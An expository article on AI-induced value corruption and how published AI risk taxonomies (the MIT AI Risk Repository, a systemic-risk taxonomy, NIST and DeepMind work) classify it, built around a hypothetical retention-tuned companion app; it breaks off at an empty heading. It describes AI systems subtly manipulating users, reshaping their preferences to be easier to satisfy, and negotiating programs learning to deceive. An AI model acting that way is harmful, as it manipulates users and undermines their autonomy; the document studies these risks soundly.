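# AI-Induced Value Corruption in AI Risk Taxonomies

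## What value corruption means and what a risk taxonomy does

AI-induced value corruption is a change for the worse in what people hold important, caused by their dealings with AI systems. It is a concern in AI safety, the study of how AI systems could do harm and how to prevent it. Researchers in that field have worked more on getting machines to act on human values than on what machines might do to those values. The programmer and essayist Wei Dai raised the second problem with AI safety researchers in 2018. McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) also found it when they reviewed 172 articles on bringing AI systems into line with human values. Their paper, *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, includes among the risks that autonomous systems might alter the values humans hold. One version of this risk, taken from the philosopher Shannon Vallor, is "moral deskilling", in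 which long interaction with such systems may damage people's own morals.

A risk taxonomy is a published scheme that sorts possible harms from AI into categories. Companies, regulators and researchers use these schemes to decide what to look for. Whether and where value corruption fits in them depends a good deal on what the term means, and people mix several meanings of it in everyday speech.

### Beliefs, attitudes, preferences and values

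Suppose Ruth lives beside a wood that the town council may clear for housing. She thinks the trees keep the lower streets from flooding. This is a belief, a judgement that something is true or false, and a drainage engineer could show her it is mistaken. She opposes the council's plan, which is an attitude, a favourable or unfavourable view of a particular issue or object. If the council offered her a choice of sites, she would put the houses on the old goods yard first, the playing fields second and the wood last. This ranking of particular options is a preference. Behind all this, she holds that living nature deserves protection whether or not anyone profits from it, and this conviction also affects her view of a dam in another country, what she buys and how she votes. It is a value, a guiding principle that holds across situations and shapes how a person judges actions and circumstances.

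Foresters have had practical reasons to distinguish between values, beliefs and attitudes. Allen, Wickwar and colleagues (2009) wrote *Values, Beliefs, and Attitudes Technical Guide* for US Forest Service staff who had to understand public disputes over land. The guide describes a spectrum of values from human-centred, which holds that forests exist for the benefits they give people, to nature-centred. In a 1994 survey cited in the guide, people at the nature-centred end were more likely to support a ban on clearcutting, while people at the human-centred end favoured economic uses, including logging in wilderness areas. Values therefore help to predict attitudes but do not fully determine them, because attitudes also arise from beliefs.

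Ruth could therefore drop her opposition with her values intact, if the engineer shows her that the streets will stay dry and the council promises to plant twice the area elsewhere. She could also keep opposing the plan while her value fades, because by now she is mostly worried about the price of her house. Anyone who judged her values only by her attitude to the plan would be wrong in both cases.

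Shalom Schwartz, the psychologist who designed the European Social Survey's values questionnaire, defines values in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations* (2023) as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Since several values can lie behind any one opinion, he calls it "hazardous" to infer values from answers about specific issues. He illustrates this with a well-known set of four survey items that sorts people into "materialists" and "post-materialists" by the goals they choose for their country. When researchers replaced the item "fighting rising prices" with "creating more jobs", the number of materialists changed substantially. The jobs item produced more materialists when unemployment was high, and the prices item produced more when inflation was high, so the number could change without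 any change in people's deeper principles.

Two further features of Schwartz's account matter for what AI might do. People rank their values by importance, so a value usually moves up or down in the ranking rather than vanishing. And one of his ten basic values, benevolence, is concern for the welfare of people one has frequent personal contact with, such as friends and family. It covers loyalty, helpfulness and forgiveness. Ruth's concern for the wood falls under a separate, wider value that Schwartz calls universalism.

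McKinlay and colleagues found that the articles on AI they reviewed used "values", "goals" and "preferences" interchangeably. The distinction matters because a program that records which videos a person clicks on has, at best, a record of their preferences. If the clicks change, the person's values may have changed, but so may their beliefs or the videos on offer.

### Drift and corruption

Bardi and Goodwin, in *The Dual Route to Value Change*, define value change as a change in the importance of a value, which shows up when a person rates or ranks it differently on a questionnaire. Psychologists long stressed how stable values are, and Bardi and Goodwin give some reasons for this stability: people remember events that fit their values better than events that don't, and they reinterpret the latter. Values can still change, as in a study they cite where employees whose jobs required them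 to direct their own work had become more self-directed in outlook ten years later. Steinert (2023), in *Psychology and Value*, a review of the psychological literature, judges that most value change probably happens involuntarily, as people mature or their circumstances change, and that emigration produces some of the clearest shifts. But Steinert also reports that researchers found no significant effect on people's values in Central and Eastern Europe five or six years after the communist regimes fell.

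Value drift is the name for gradual change of this kind, which nobody need intend. The term does not say whether the change is good or bad. (Some AI researchers use it for machines. In *The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (2026), for instance, it measures how far simulated characters, played by language models, move from the values they started with. Value corruption concerns drift in people.)

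Value corruption is value change that is bad by some stated standard, and that standard has to come from outside the measurement. Bardi and Goodwin mention two studies that followed MBA students through their courses and found that values of self-advancement rose while values of concern for others fell. Even if they accept the same data, a critic of business schools will see this as corruption, while a dean may think the students have just stopped pretending.

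A change in someone's values can count as corrupt because the new values are worse than the old, or because the change bypassed the person's ability to judge and correct it. These two standards can easily give different results. A man who knows the arguments and reasons his way into contempt for his neighbours has been corrupted only by the first standard. If a trick makes a miser generous, the change is corrupt only by the second. Philosophers have proposed several tests of legitimate change, which do not all give the same answers.

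Not every change in a person's present values is a corruption of them. If it were, the spread of opposition to slavery would count as corruption. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) gives a technical version of this argument. It simulates imaginary users paired with personal AI assistants, each with a model of its user's values, as the world around them changes. Assistants that held to the old values hindered timely adaptation and could leave individuals and groups stuck. The simulation is deliberately abstract and offers no evidence about real users, but it shows how an AI system can do harm by holding values in place as well as by changing them.

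### Three channels

AI systems could influence people's values through persuasion, companionship or recommendation. A person who hears a chatbot defend the same principle well many times may come to give it more weight. Someone who treats a system as a friend or partner may adopt the priorities that its replies reward, much as a newcomer adopts those of a group. Recommendation software selects what a person sees next, and someone who spends every evening with one sort of material may come to regard the things praised in it as important.

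Bardi and Goodwin did not write about AI, but their model suggests how each channel might work and which might work best. They name five things that help values to change: direct persuasion; priming, in which a cue calls a value to mind without the person noticing; adaptation to a new situation; identification with a group; and the wish for consistency, which includes the habit of inferring one's values from one's own behaviour. The effect of a single influence normally wears off. Lasting change usually needs repeated influence in the same direction, until the person sees things through the new priority by habit, although one occasion of hard thinking can sometimes be enough.

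Bardi and Goodwin believe that most value change does not come from direct persuasion, because people notice it and resist it, especially when it targets values rather than attitudes. If the same holds for AI, a chatbot that argues is less worrying than companions and recommendation feeds, which repeat themselves daily and need not argue for anything. This is an inference from work on migrants, employees and students, and it may not hold for software. Still, it is a reason not to rely only on persuasion experiments, most of which measure attitudes.

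### A companion app

A hypothetical company sells a companion app, a chatbot that plays the part of a friend, and tunes it for retention, the share of users who keep coming back. Its engineers try many small variations in tone, timing and memory, and keep those that hold users longest. Over three years, the users come to value time with friends less than they did. Nobody at the company intended this, every user consented to the terms, and most say they are content.

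The app can change how much a user values her friends without ever criticizing them. It replies late at night, keeps track of details such as her difficult manager's name, and requires no favors such as help moving house. She may choose to stay home one evening at a time and, after several hundred evenings, conclude that friends never mattered that much to her.

She may have changed only a belief, and now think, for example, that her friends are too busy to see her. Or she may have changed a preference, so that she now enjoys spending a Tuesday talking to the app but would still drive through the night if a friend were in trouble. Her values have changed only if friendship now counts for less across the board, when she decides where to live, whom to help and what to forgive. Suppose that it does, for many users. This is the hardest version of the case, and the one that matters here.

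The users' contentment is evidence in the app's favour. Adults are entitled to rearrange their lives, some of the lost friendships may have been poor ones, and a person who had no friends may have gained something. But it is hard to take the users' word as final, because they judge their lives by their present ranking of values, in which what they lost no longer counts for much. We also can't rely on them to notice the change, since Steinert reports that people usually perceive their own values as stable and seldom question them. Their consent is limited too, because they agreed to talk to a chatbot but nobody asked them about the three years as a whole.

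### What the documents are for

Four kinds of document might record such a case, and they serve different purposes. The taxonomy supplies the headings. A threat model describes who or what could cause a harm, by which steps, to whom, and with what result. Security engineers developed threat modeling with attackers in mind, but the companion app case has no attacker. It involves a sales target, a long series of harmless-looking design choices, and a population whose priorities have shifted. A threat model can still describe this without naming an adversary.

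A risk register is an organisation's internal list of risks, each with an owner, a likelihood, a severity, an indicator and a response. The app's risk is harder to record here. Its natural owner is the product team, whose success the company measures by retention. Its indicator would have to be repeated measurements of what users value, which a company has no commercial reason to collect. An incident database gathers reports of past harms so that others can learn from them. An entry normally needs a dated event and someone who was harmed, but no user of the app could name the day their values changed, and most would deny that they had changed at all.

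The headings in a taxonomy matter because people build other documents from them. An evaluation team working from the taxonomy's categories will test whether an app encourages self-harm or leaks private messages. If no category covers changes in values, the app can pass every test even if it changes its users' values. A doctor or relative who notices such a change will report it under the nearest category on the incident form, such as "emotional dependence" or "other". A researcher who later counts the reports will find none of value corruption and may conclude that it is rare, when the form had no way to record it. Funders who base their priorities on the same headings will then see little reason to pay for a study that could correct the count.

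Still, not every conceivable harm needs its own category. A category changes nothing if no one is responsible for it and no test measures it, and a list of several hundred gives an evaluation team little idea where to start. An existing category may also cover the case well enough. If measures against dependence would have kept the app's users in touch with their friends, a separate category for harm to their values would add paperwork and might count the same harm twice.

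One question the app raises is which heading it belongs under. It looks like dependence if the main concern is that users would find it hard to give up, and like manipulation if the tuning worked by exploiting weaknesses in their reasoning. It looks structural if rival companies all had to chase retention or lose their customers, because the fault then lies in the market. It could also be classed as value corruption, if the change in values is itself the harm and the other headings only describe how it came about. The choice of heading decides who has to act, and a clinician, a consumer regulator and a competition authority would each respond differently.

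The other question is how severe it is. One user may lose little, such as an occasional dinner with friends. If ten million users each spend one fewer evening a month with friends, the total is 120 million evenings a year, even though nobody has filed a complaint. It is not obvious that a severity scale should count this total, since evenings are behaviour and the worry was about values. The rating also depends on whether the change would reverse if the company closed the app. If users went back to their friends within a month, the harm would be close to a nuisance. A reviewer would have to score the same row of the register very differently if users had forgotten why they ever wanted to see their friends, or if their children had grown up with the new ranking and knew no other.

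## What published risk maps record about changes in human values

A published map of AI risks may omit changes in human values, mention them under a heading meant for something else, or give them their own heading. It may also rate their severity. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024) is the best place to check whether value change has a usual heading, because it sorts previously published risk categories into a single scheme. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) maintains the scheme as an online database.

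### How the team built the repository

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic articles, and seven preprint servers for documents that proposed a framework or taxonomy of AI risks. The search and suggestions from experts produced 17,288 articles. Two authors screened 7,945 of them, using software that learns from each decision and ranks the remaining articles by likely relevance. They stopped when they no longer found relevant articles, left the rest unread, and kept 43. Experts later recommended another 44 documents, of which 22 qualified, so the April 2025 edition covers 65 documents and 1,612 risks.

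For each risk, one person copied the original wording into a spreadsheet with its page number, and another coded it against two schemes. The team built each scheme by trying to fit the risks into an existing taxonomy and changing it only where they didn't fit. It started with a 2016 taxonomy by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy for the causes of risk, and a 2022 taxonomy of language-model risks by Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind for the kinds of harm.

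The causal scheme classifies each risk by entity, intent and timing. Entity is whether a human or an AI system causes the risk. Intent is whether the harm is an expected or unexpected outcome of pursuing a goal. Timing is whether the risk arises before or after deployment, the point at which ordinary users get the product. Each part has an "Other" option for unclear cases. The database attributes 41% of risks to AI systems and 39% to human decisions. It classifies 34% as intentional and 35% as unintentional. After deployment is the timing given for 62% of risks.

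The companion app from the previous section fits this scheme fairly well. The loss of interest in friends arises after deployment, as an unexpected outcome of pursuing retention, so a coder would mark it unintentional. If an internal survey then revealed the problem and the company carried on, the outcome would be expected and the code would change to intentional, even though nobody wanted it. The entity code depends on phrasing. It would be human for "companies tune the app for retention" and AI for "the chatbot draws users away from friends". Slattery and colleagues acknowledge that authors who hold developers responsible often write that "the model generates" something, and that the coders followed the wording. The scheme also doesn't record duration, so a change of mind in one evening gets the same code as a change of priorities over three years.

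### Where the word "values" appears

The second scheme sorts risks by kind of harm into seven domains: discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and the safety, failures and limitations of AI systems. These divide into 24 subdomains, none of which is named for change in human values. The project's current web page, the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, lists the same 24.

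The short definitions of these subdomains mention human values only once, in 7.1, "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values", which covers systems that act against ethical standards or against what their designers or users want. This definition uses human values as the standard for judging a system and doesn't cover damage to those values. If the app's users came to give friendship as low a priority as the app's design does, the conflict between app and users would shrink, and a reviewer working from 7.1 would have less to report.

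The longer description of subdomain 7.3, on lack of capability or robustness, does cover changing values. It notes that ideas of what is right differ between cultures, individuals and periods, and that a system may reason about moral questions in an obsolete way. The simulated assistants in the previous section failed in this way, keeping old values as people's values changed. The description presents value change as something engineers have to keep up with, and leaves out the possibility that the system caused it.

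Other definitions do cover effects on people's minds. They describe misinformation as leading to inaccurate beliefs, targeted manipulation as affecting "beliefs or behavior", and influence at scale as affecting public opinion and behaviour. No heading covers changes to the guiding principles behind people's beliefs, attitudes and conduct.

### The nearest headings

Six subdomains could plausibly include risks of value change. The table gives each one's share of all risks in the April 2025 edition, the share of documents that mention it, and how many of its risks the coders marked as intentional.

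| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Marked intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | 4% | 32% | 12% |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 33% | 16% |
| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 90% |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | 5% | 40% | 81% |
| 3.2 Pollution of information ecosystem and loss of consensus reality | 1% | 16% | 6% |
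| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 35% | 37% |

Together these categories hold about a fifth of the database. A coder could file value change under them, but most of their definitions concern other things, such as fraud, surveillance and lost income, so the figures don't measure how often coders have recorded value change.

These figures are also a little old. *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) counts 1,725 risks from 74 frameworks, nine more than the figures cover. Nine frameworks cannot change the percentages very much. A subdomain that appeared in 33% of documents would now appear in about 41% if all nine mentioned it and about 29% if none did. Some change is likely, though. FM magazine's *Research uncovers 'critical' knowledge gaps in AI governance* put loss of consensus reality at 12% of frameworks in 2024, and a year later the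 figure was 16%. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) describes the nine added frameworks. One of them, by Chin, treats gradual loss of control as a catastrophic risk alongside sudden loss of control. So the database is covering slow harms somewhat more, though it does not label them as changes in values.

Slattery and colleagues also wrote a longer description of each subdomain, drawn from the documents they had coded, and these come closer to describing value change than the short definitions do. The description of overreliance suggests that people may withdraw from human relationships as AI systems get better at simulating satisfying company, and that a "widespread preference for interacting with AIs" could weaken social ties. This treats a change in preference as one of the causes, but the resulting harm is psychological distress, because people often need reciprocal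 relationships to be well. A contented user of the companion app does not fit this category well, since her ties to her friends are weaker but she is not distressed, and the description gives no other reason for concern.

The scheme's closest wording is probably in its description of lost agency, which raises the possibility that AI systems will steer a person's life away from their "original aspirations and desires", which could limit their growth and keep them from a fulfilling life. The word "original" leaves room for a person whose desires have since changed and who feels no conflict. On this reading, the description would cover the app's users. On a more natural reading, the person's aspirations stay the same but their life departs from them, as when someone who wanted to be a nurse becomes an accountant on an AI system's advice. "Aspirations and desires" may also mean only preferences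 about one's own career or home, which can change while the person's values stay the same.

The entry on consensus reality mostly covers facts and trust, but it includes the possibility that groups may come to disagree about "what is true or important". Judging what is important is a matter of values, so the entry briefly touches on value change. The definition of cultural devaluation includes "reduced appreciation for human skills", which is also a change in what people value, though a narrow one.

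The last column of the table shows that none of these headings fits value drift, which is unintended influence on what people consider important. The two that deal directly with influence, 4.1 and 4.3, consist almost entirely of deliberate acts, such as propaganda and scams. The headings that allow for accidents cover dependence, delegation and disagreement about facts.

Lost agency is the vaguest of the six. The coders could not settle on a human or an AI system as the cause for 45% of its risks, and they found the intent unclear for 45%, though the two groups may overlap. The subdomain has only some forty records, so a few decisions could shift these shares noticeably. Slattery and colleagues suggest that a spread like this means either that the literature disagrees about the risk or that the risk is more complex than others, and both seem likely for value change.

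### What the filing rules do

If one of the 65 documents had described the companion app in full, including that its users had come to give friendship a lower priority, the coder would still have had to choose the "single most relevant category", probably overreliance. A search of the spreadsheet could still have found the passage about friendship, but the paper's counts would have shown only one more case of overreliance.

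*A Survey of the Potential Long-term Impacts of AI*, published by Sam Clarke and Jess Whittlestone in 2022, lists values in its subtitle among five things that AI could change in the long term. Slattery and colleagues included the paper in their repository and coded its risks under nine subdomains, including loss of agency, loss of consensus reality and AI in conflict with human values. Someone who read only the repository's totals could not tell that they included a survey of changes in values.

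The repository's team wanted broad classifications, so it excluded documents about a single category of risk. It also excluded book chapters, theses, commentaries and anything not in English. A book chapter on how AI might change people's morals would have been excluded for both its format and its narrow subject. These rules are sensible for building a general map, but they exclude much of the literature where one would expect to find discussion of value change. The repository is therefore much better evidence of how people classify AI risks than of what has been written about value change.

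Value change seems to have no heading of its own because it fits passably in six existing places, and the team's method alters categories only when something does not fit. A shortage of documents on the subject probably isn't the reason. AI welfare and rights has its own subdomain, even though only two documents discuss it and it accounts for less than 1% of risks. The team had to add that subdomain because nothing in Weidinger's taxonomy covered it.

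Those six places may be enough, since not every harm needs its own heading, but not if someone can use an AI system moderately, make all her own decisions and still end up caring about different things. This question can't be settled from the repository, which records what is labeled a risk in its sources without testing whether the label fits.

Slattery and colleagues also write that their database "does not convey the impact or likelihood of risks", and warn that including a risk does not endorse its significance. Only eight of the 65 documents explicitly define risk. The low profile of value change in the database therefore does not mean that researchers judged it to be mild.

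### Irreversible change

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) is a better test in some ways, because it deals only with harms to whole societies or economies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, led the work and is also one of the repository's ten authors, so the two maps are not entirely independent. The team found 1,781 documents in three academic databases, removed duplicates, screened 1,452 titles and abstracts and kept 86. From these it drew up 13 categories of systemic risk and 50 sources, meaning things that contribute to a risk.

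Early on, the introduction cites the legal scholar Noam Kolt for the claim that automated AI can "distort societal values" and spread misinformation, which can erode trust. But none of the paper's 13 categories is specifically about value change. The closest is "Irreversible change", which covers deep and lasting damage to social organisation, "cultural norms" and human relationships that may be difficult or impossible to undo.

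Cultural norms are close to values but not the same. A norm is a shared expectation about how to behave, and it can outlast the value behind it, as when a family still gathers every New Year although none of them would now put family first. People may also go on valuing privacy long after everyone expects them to share their location. Still, a reviewer could record the companion app here, under human relationships, and this is the only heading in either map about a slow change in how people live together.

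The word "irreversible" makes this heading difficult to apply, because a reviewer must already believe the change would be hard to undo, and nobody knows whether that is true for the companion app. If the change proved easy to reverse, the case would have to go under another category, and none obviously fits. "Information" covers communication and how people come to know things, and "Fundamental rights" covers large-scale violations. Unlike this heading, which requires a nearly permanent change, the MIT scheme has places for mild cases and doesn't mention permanence.

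Persuasion appears in this taxonomy only as a source of risk. Three entries cover the ability of AI to persuade, the widespread use of persuasion tools, and the advertising business that pays for much of the internet. The entry on persuasion tools refers to "systemic harm" without specifying it. "Indifference to human values" is also listed as a source, but it describes machines whose goals diverge from ours, so human values are again the standard for judging machines. The entry most relevant to value change may be the one on the difficulty of perceiving and measuring harms that are subtle or take a long time. It would apply to a population that had changed its priorities and was content with the new ones.

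The missing category is more likely due to the taxonomy's search terms than to a bias against gradual harm, since its conclusion compares systemic risks to climate change, whose effects build up over time. The team searched for phrases such as "existential risk", "structural harm" and "societal impact" alongside "artificial intelligence". An article on moral change or the philosophy of technology could discuss the corruption of values at length without using any of these phrases. The team acknowledges in the paper that it may have missed important terms.

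It also gives no severity ratings. The team listed the categories alphabetically because their relative importance may vary with context and time, so the place of "Irreversible change" in the list does not indicate its severity. The team took no position on how plausible any category was.

### Three official maps

Slattery and colleagues coded three important risk maps from governments and official bodies. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a profile of the risks of generative AI in 2024. China's national committee for cybersecurity standards, TC260, released its *AI Safety Governance Framework* the same year. A large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wrote the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025. The codings do not cover the later version 2.0 of the Chinese framework or the 2026 edition of the international report.

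The three documents differ in which of the six headings nearest to value change they cover. The coders found overreliance but not loss of agency in the NIST profile, loss of agency but not overreliance in the Chinese framework, and neither in the international report. They marked cultural devaluation for NIST and the international report, and loss of consensus reality only for the Chinese framework. Only heading 4.1, influence at scale, appears in all three. It also has the highest share of risks marked intentional of the six, at nine in ten. On this evidence, the official maps all include the risk that someone may use AI to influence public opinion, but they overlap little on other risks close to value change.

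The evidence is thin, however. A mark means that one coder found at least one risk of that kind in the document. The scheme has no category for value change, so the coder would have recorded even a long passage on it under another category. One of the paper's tables also appears to have swapped the rows for the Chinese framework and a survey by Emilio Ferrara, so the comparison here uses the more detailed table, in which the labels look right.

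Slattery and colleagues quote definitions of risk from two of these documents. NIST's definition combines the probability of an event with the size of its consequences, but value drift has no event. A reviewer could invent one, such as "a tenth of users rank friendship lower within three years", and estimate its probability, though somebody would first have to choose the threshold and then survey the users. The international report's definition combines the probability and severity of a harm, which suits a gradual process better. It also requires the reviewer to decide that the change is a harm, which is usually what people disagree about when values change.

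The MIT AI Risk Initiative had a language model rate how well about 1,000 governance documents, most of them American and many only proposals, covered each of the 24 subdomains. Security, governance failure, robustness, privacy and transparency had the most coverage. The five with the least were cultural devaluation, AI welfare, multi-agent risks, concentration of power and environmental harm. Overreliance and loss of agency were in neither group. The Initiative cautions that the model tended to mark a risk as covered whenever a document used governance language, so these rankings are only approximate. It suggests that lawmakers may favour risks for which technical or legal tools already exist. If so, value change would be at a disadvantage even with its own heading, because regulators have no ready way to measure it.

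The table sets out the answers for each map. For the three official documents it relies on the coding by Slattery and colleagues.

| Map | Change in human values | Nearest headings | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT AI Risk Repository (Slattery and colleagues) | No subdomain; at least one source document has it in its subtitle | Overreliance; loss of agency and autonomy | No ratings |
| *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* | In the introduction, but not among the 13 categories | Irreversible change | No ratings; alphabetical order |
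| NIST generative AI profile, 2024 | The coding has no category for it | Overreliance; influence at scale; cultural devaluation | Not coded; defines risk by an event's probability and consequences |
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 | The coding has no category for it | Influence at scale; targeted manipulation; cultural devaluation | Not coded; defines risk by a harm's probability and severity |
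| China's *AI Safety Governance Framework*, 2024 | The coding has no category for it | Loss of agency; influence at scale; targeted manipulation; loss of consensus reality | Not coded |

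## The view that it is a harm of dependence and lost autonomy

Value change can be classified as a harm that a product does to its user. A reviewer who takes this view groups the companion app with chatbots that people trust too much or can't give up, and asks whether its users still run their own lives. Researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, developed the view most fully, in taxonomies published in 2021 and 2022 and a much longer study of AI assistants in 2024. The MIT team built its scheme from the 2022 taxonomy, which helps explain why the closest headings to value change in its repository are overreliance and lost agency.

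### From private data to manipulation

Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, sorted 21 risks into six areas: discrimination, exclusion and toxicity; information hazards, such as leaks of private data; misinformation; malicious uses; human-computer interaction; and automation, access and environmental harm. They finished the paper in the summer of 2021, before most chatbots and voice assistants ran on language models, the text-predicting programs behind today's chatbots.

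One of the three entries in the area on human-computer interaction concerns anthropomorphism, or attributing human traits to things that lack them. A user who feels she is talking to a person may credit the program with empathy and rely on it where that is unsafe. In the entry's invented example, an anxious user asks for therapy and the chatbot claims to be "a fully qualified CBT practitioner". Another entry concerns stereotypes, as when assistants present themselves as submissive women.

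The remaining entry, on trust, nudging and manipulation, comes closest to value change. Weidinger and colleagues observe that a speaker can influence what someone thinks about, believes and does without her noticing, for instance by choosing the themes or framing the debate. But they mainly worry about privacy, and fear that a chatbot will steer the conversation towards topics on which people reveal more about themselves. They cite a study in which people told a human-like chatbot more than a machine-like one. The entry has two titles, one ending in "nudging or manipulation" and the other in "to obtain private information". An engineer following this entry would check what information the companion app collects about a user's friends, but would have no reason to check whether the app changes her opinion of them.

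A short passage at the end of this entry fits the app better. It compares chatbots to recommender systems and warns that a chatbot optimised for the same metrics might polarise people, encourage excessive use and leave them feeling that their time was "not well spent". The last of these effects doesn't match the app, because its users are content with it.

The gaps are partly deliberate. Weidinger and colleagues left out risks that depend on a specific application or on abilities several years away. They labelled each risk "observed" or "anticipated", and of these three, they labelled only stereotyping "observed".

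The revised version, *Taxonomy of risks posed by language models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022), kept the total of 21 risks and the six areas, with small changes of name. It gave nudging, deception and manipulation their own entry, separate from privacy. People show well-known biases in conversation, and a chatbot might learn to exploit them in pursuit of some other goal. The evidence was an experiment in which two programs negotiating in ordinary language learned to deceive, although nobody had designed them to. The revision dropped the comparison with recommender systems from this area and still classed the entries on trust, overreliance and manipulation as "anticipated".

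The revision does discuss values, but under discrimination. A model trained on the texts of one period may keep that period's norms and values "locked in". Weidinger and colleagues give the example of "queer", a slur that its targets later reclaimed, and warn that a model might obstruct or miss such a change. They are worried here about technology that keeps values from changing, as the simulated assistants in the first section did. They discuss personal autonomy under misinformation, where they write that a model may threaten it by causing a false belief. The companion app need never tell its users anything false, so this concern wouldn't apply to it either.

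### Self-actualisation harms

Two years later, *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) gave the subject more space, devoting three of its twenty chapters to it, one each on influence, anthropomorphism and appropriate relationships. The report studies programs that plan and carry out series of actions for a user.

The chapter on influence lists five kinds of harm: physical and psychological, privacy, economic, sociocultural and political, and self-actualisation. Self-actualisation harms keep people from living what the chapter calls a "personally fulfilling life". An assistant may manipulate an individual user through small shifts in behaviour that add up until she loses control over where her life is going. She may also hand important choices to a system that flatters her and sounds authoritative, and come to trust herself less. If it does her thinking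 for her, she may lose skills or never develop them.

Gabriel and colleagues also describe a problem with systems that keep adjusting to their users. Such a system is supposed to learn a person's preferences, but it can also raise its score by changing them to ones that are easier to satisfy. Learning and changing preferences can look the same from the outside. If a user spends more time with a companion app each month, its engineers may conclude that they understand her better, when they have actually taught her to want what the app provides.

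At the societal level, the concern is that assistants could weaken collective self-determination, a community's ability to decide its own goals, by heavily influencing public opinion or mediating democratic processes.

This describes the companion app better than anything in the two earlier works, because the change is slow and can come from ordinary optimisation. Still, "subtle behavioural shifts" are what accumulate, and the passage doesn't specify who must view the resulting life as one that "may be viewed as problematic". If the user must, then a contented user has suffered no harm. If her sister or a regulator must, they need a standard for judging her life, and "personally fulfilling" doesn't provide one.

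The entry also became harder to use once it entered a database. PromptRiskDB's *Self-Actualisation Harms*, a web page that reproduces the entry with the MIT repository's codes, files it under loss of human agency and autonomy, with an AI system as the cause and the harm marked as intentional. Intentional harms are rare in that subdomain. The "intentional" code fits the entry's sentence on manipulation, but not the one about developers who can't tell whether their system is learning or steering. The page also lists no mitigations, although Gabriel and colleagues propose many, because PromptRiskDB lists mitigations through the attack methods linked to each risk and links none to this one.

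### Where values appear

Gabriel and colleagues address values most directly in their chapter on anthropomorphism. They write that assistants might gain the power to "shape our core value systems" if people stopped drawing a firm line between humans and human-like machines. They add that some would regard this as a harm in itself, because it would infringe on a people's right to determine its own values and norms.

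One of the more specific worries Gabriel and colleagues raise is that human relationships will degrade. Researchers have often assumed that people befriend chatbots because they have nobody else, but some users may simply prefer a companion that is always available and never judges them. People used to such company might start to treat each other as they treat chatbots, which would undermine "the value we place on human individuality and self-expression". This is value change in the full sense, because it concerns a principle that applies to everyone a person meets. The chapter counts it among its "future harms". Gabriel and colleagues say these harms are hypothetical and cannot guide AI development on their own, but they want developers to take them seriously as a precaution.

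The chapter on relationships deals with more immediate risks. One is that AI companions remove friction from users' lives. Gabriel and colleagues quote a user of Replika, a companion app, explaining its appeal: "People come with baggage, attitude, ego. But a robot has no bad updates." A companion that always agrees gives people no reason to question themselves, and they may come to expect the same ease from other people. The other risk is emotional dependence, where a user finds it hard or impossible to part with the assistant. An assistant could exploit this to interfere with the user's "behaviours, interests, preferences, beliefs and values".

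Variants of that list recur throughout the discussion of dependence, usually with values last. The chapter doesn't consider whether interfering with a value differs from interfering with a preference. One difference is that a user is less likely to notice a change in her values than in her preferences, because she judges by the new values.

### Socioaffective alignment

The fullest extension of this work since 2024 is a theory of human-AI relationships rather than a new list of harms. *Why human-AI relationships need socioaffective alignment* (Kirk, Gabriel and colleagues, 2025) begins with how engineers usually try to make an AI system do what people want. They specify or demonstrate human goals, then check whether the system meets them. To make the problem tractable, they normally assume that the goals are stable, fixed in advance and independent of the system.

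A long relationship undermines all these assumptions because the user's goals change, partly under the influence of the system that is trying to meet them. A companion app could therefore pass every test of user satisfaction by changing what satisfies its users. Kirk and colleagues use the term "socioaffective alignment" for the study of how a system should behave when it and its user influence each other in this way. Most work on the social side of AI deals with conflicts between groups, but Kirk and colleagues want more attention to conflicts within one person, such as between her immediate and long-term well-being, or between her relationships with an AI companion and with human friends.

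Kirk and colleagues also explain why a companion might influence people more than a recommendation feed does. Feeds use a great deal of data about their users, but most people don't feel close to a feed. Three things make an exchange feel like a relationship: each side's behaviour affects the other, neither could be replaced without loss, and each meeting builds on the last. A chatbot that remembers its user and acts on her behalf can give her the impression of all three, and they argue that this impression matters more than whether the machine feels anything. They cite a 2023 report that users of Character AI, a platform for AI companions, spent four times as long on it as people spent on ChatGPT.

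This theory gives value change more weight than the taxonomies do, because it treats changes in a person's goals, judgement and identity as a central problem. It has less evidence behind it, though. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that drifting preferences have received "surprisingly little empirical attention", and that much of what scientists know about how people interact with computers comes from single sessions. Google DeepMind has also set a threshold for manipulation in its safety framework, but that threshold belongs to a different view of the problem.

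### The case for this filing

The best reason to classify value change as a harm of dependence and lost autonomy is that people can act on it without having to predict the future of civilisation or show that the change is permanent. A reviewer can identify the person harmed, the product that harmed her and the company that designed it. The company behind a companion app, for example, has a record of every variation in tone and timing it tried, and it can reverse the ones that did the damage.

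Weidinger and colleagues were vague about remedies in 2021. They traced the risks of human-computer interaction to training objectives and product design, but a later discussion of where risks originate links none of its six points of origin to this area. Gabriel and colleagues suggest more specific remedies. An assistant could avoid phrases such as "I feel", remember less about its user, speak in a clearly artificial voice, or suggest a break after a long session. Developers should never design an assistant to create dependence, for instance by having it tell users that it missed them. They could also adopt the professional norms of therapists, who combine friendliness with emotional distance. Some of these measures have drawbacks, since an assistant that remembers less about its user is less helpful.

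Classifying the case this way also seems to spare a reviewer from ranking other people's values, which is a considerable advantage in a society where people disagree about how to live. Gabriel and colleagues describe only minimum standards for a relationship with an assistant, because users may reasonably disagree about what a good one looks like. A reviewer can therefore object to the way the app weakened a woman's friendships without claiming that everyone should have friends.

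### The contented user

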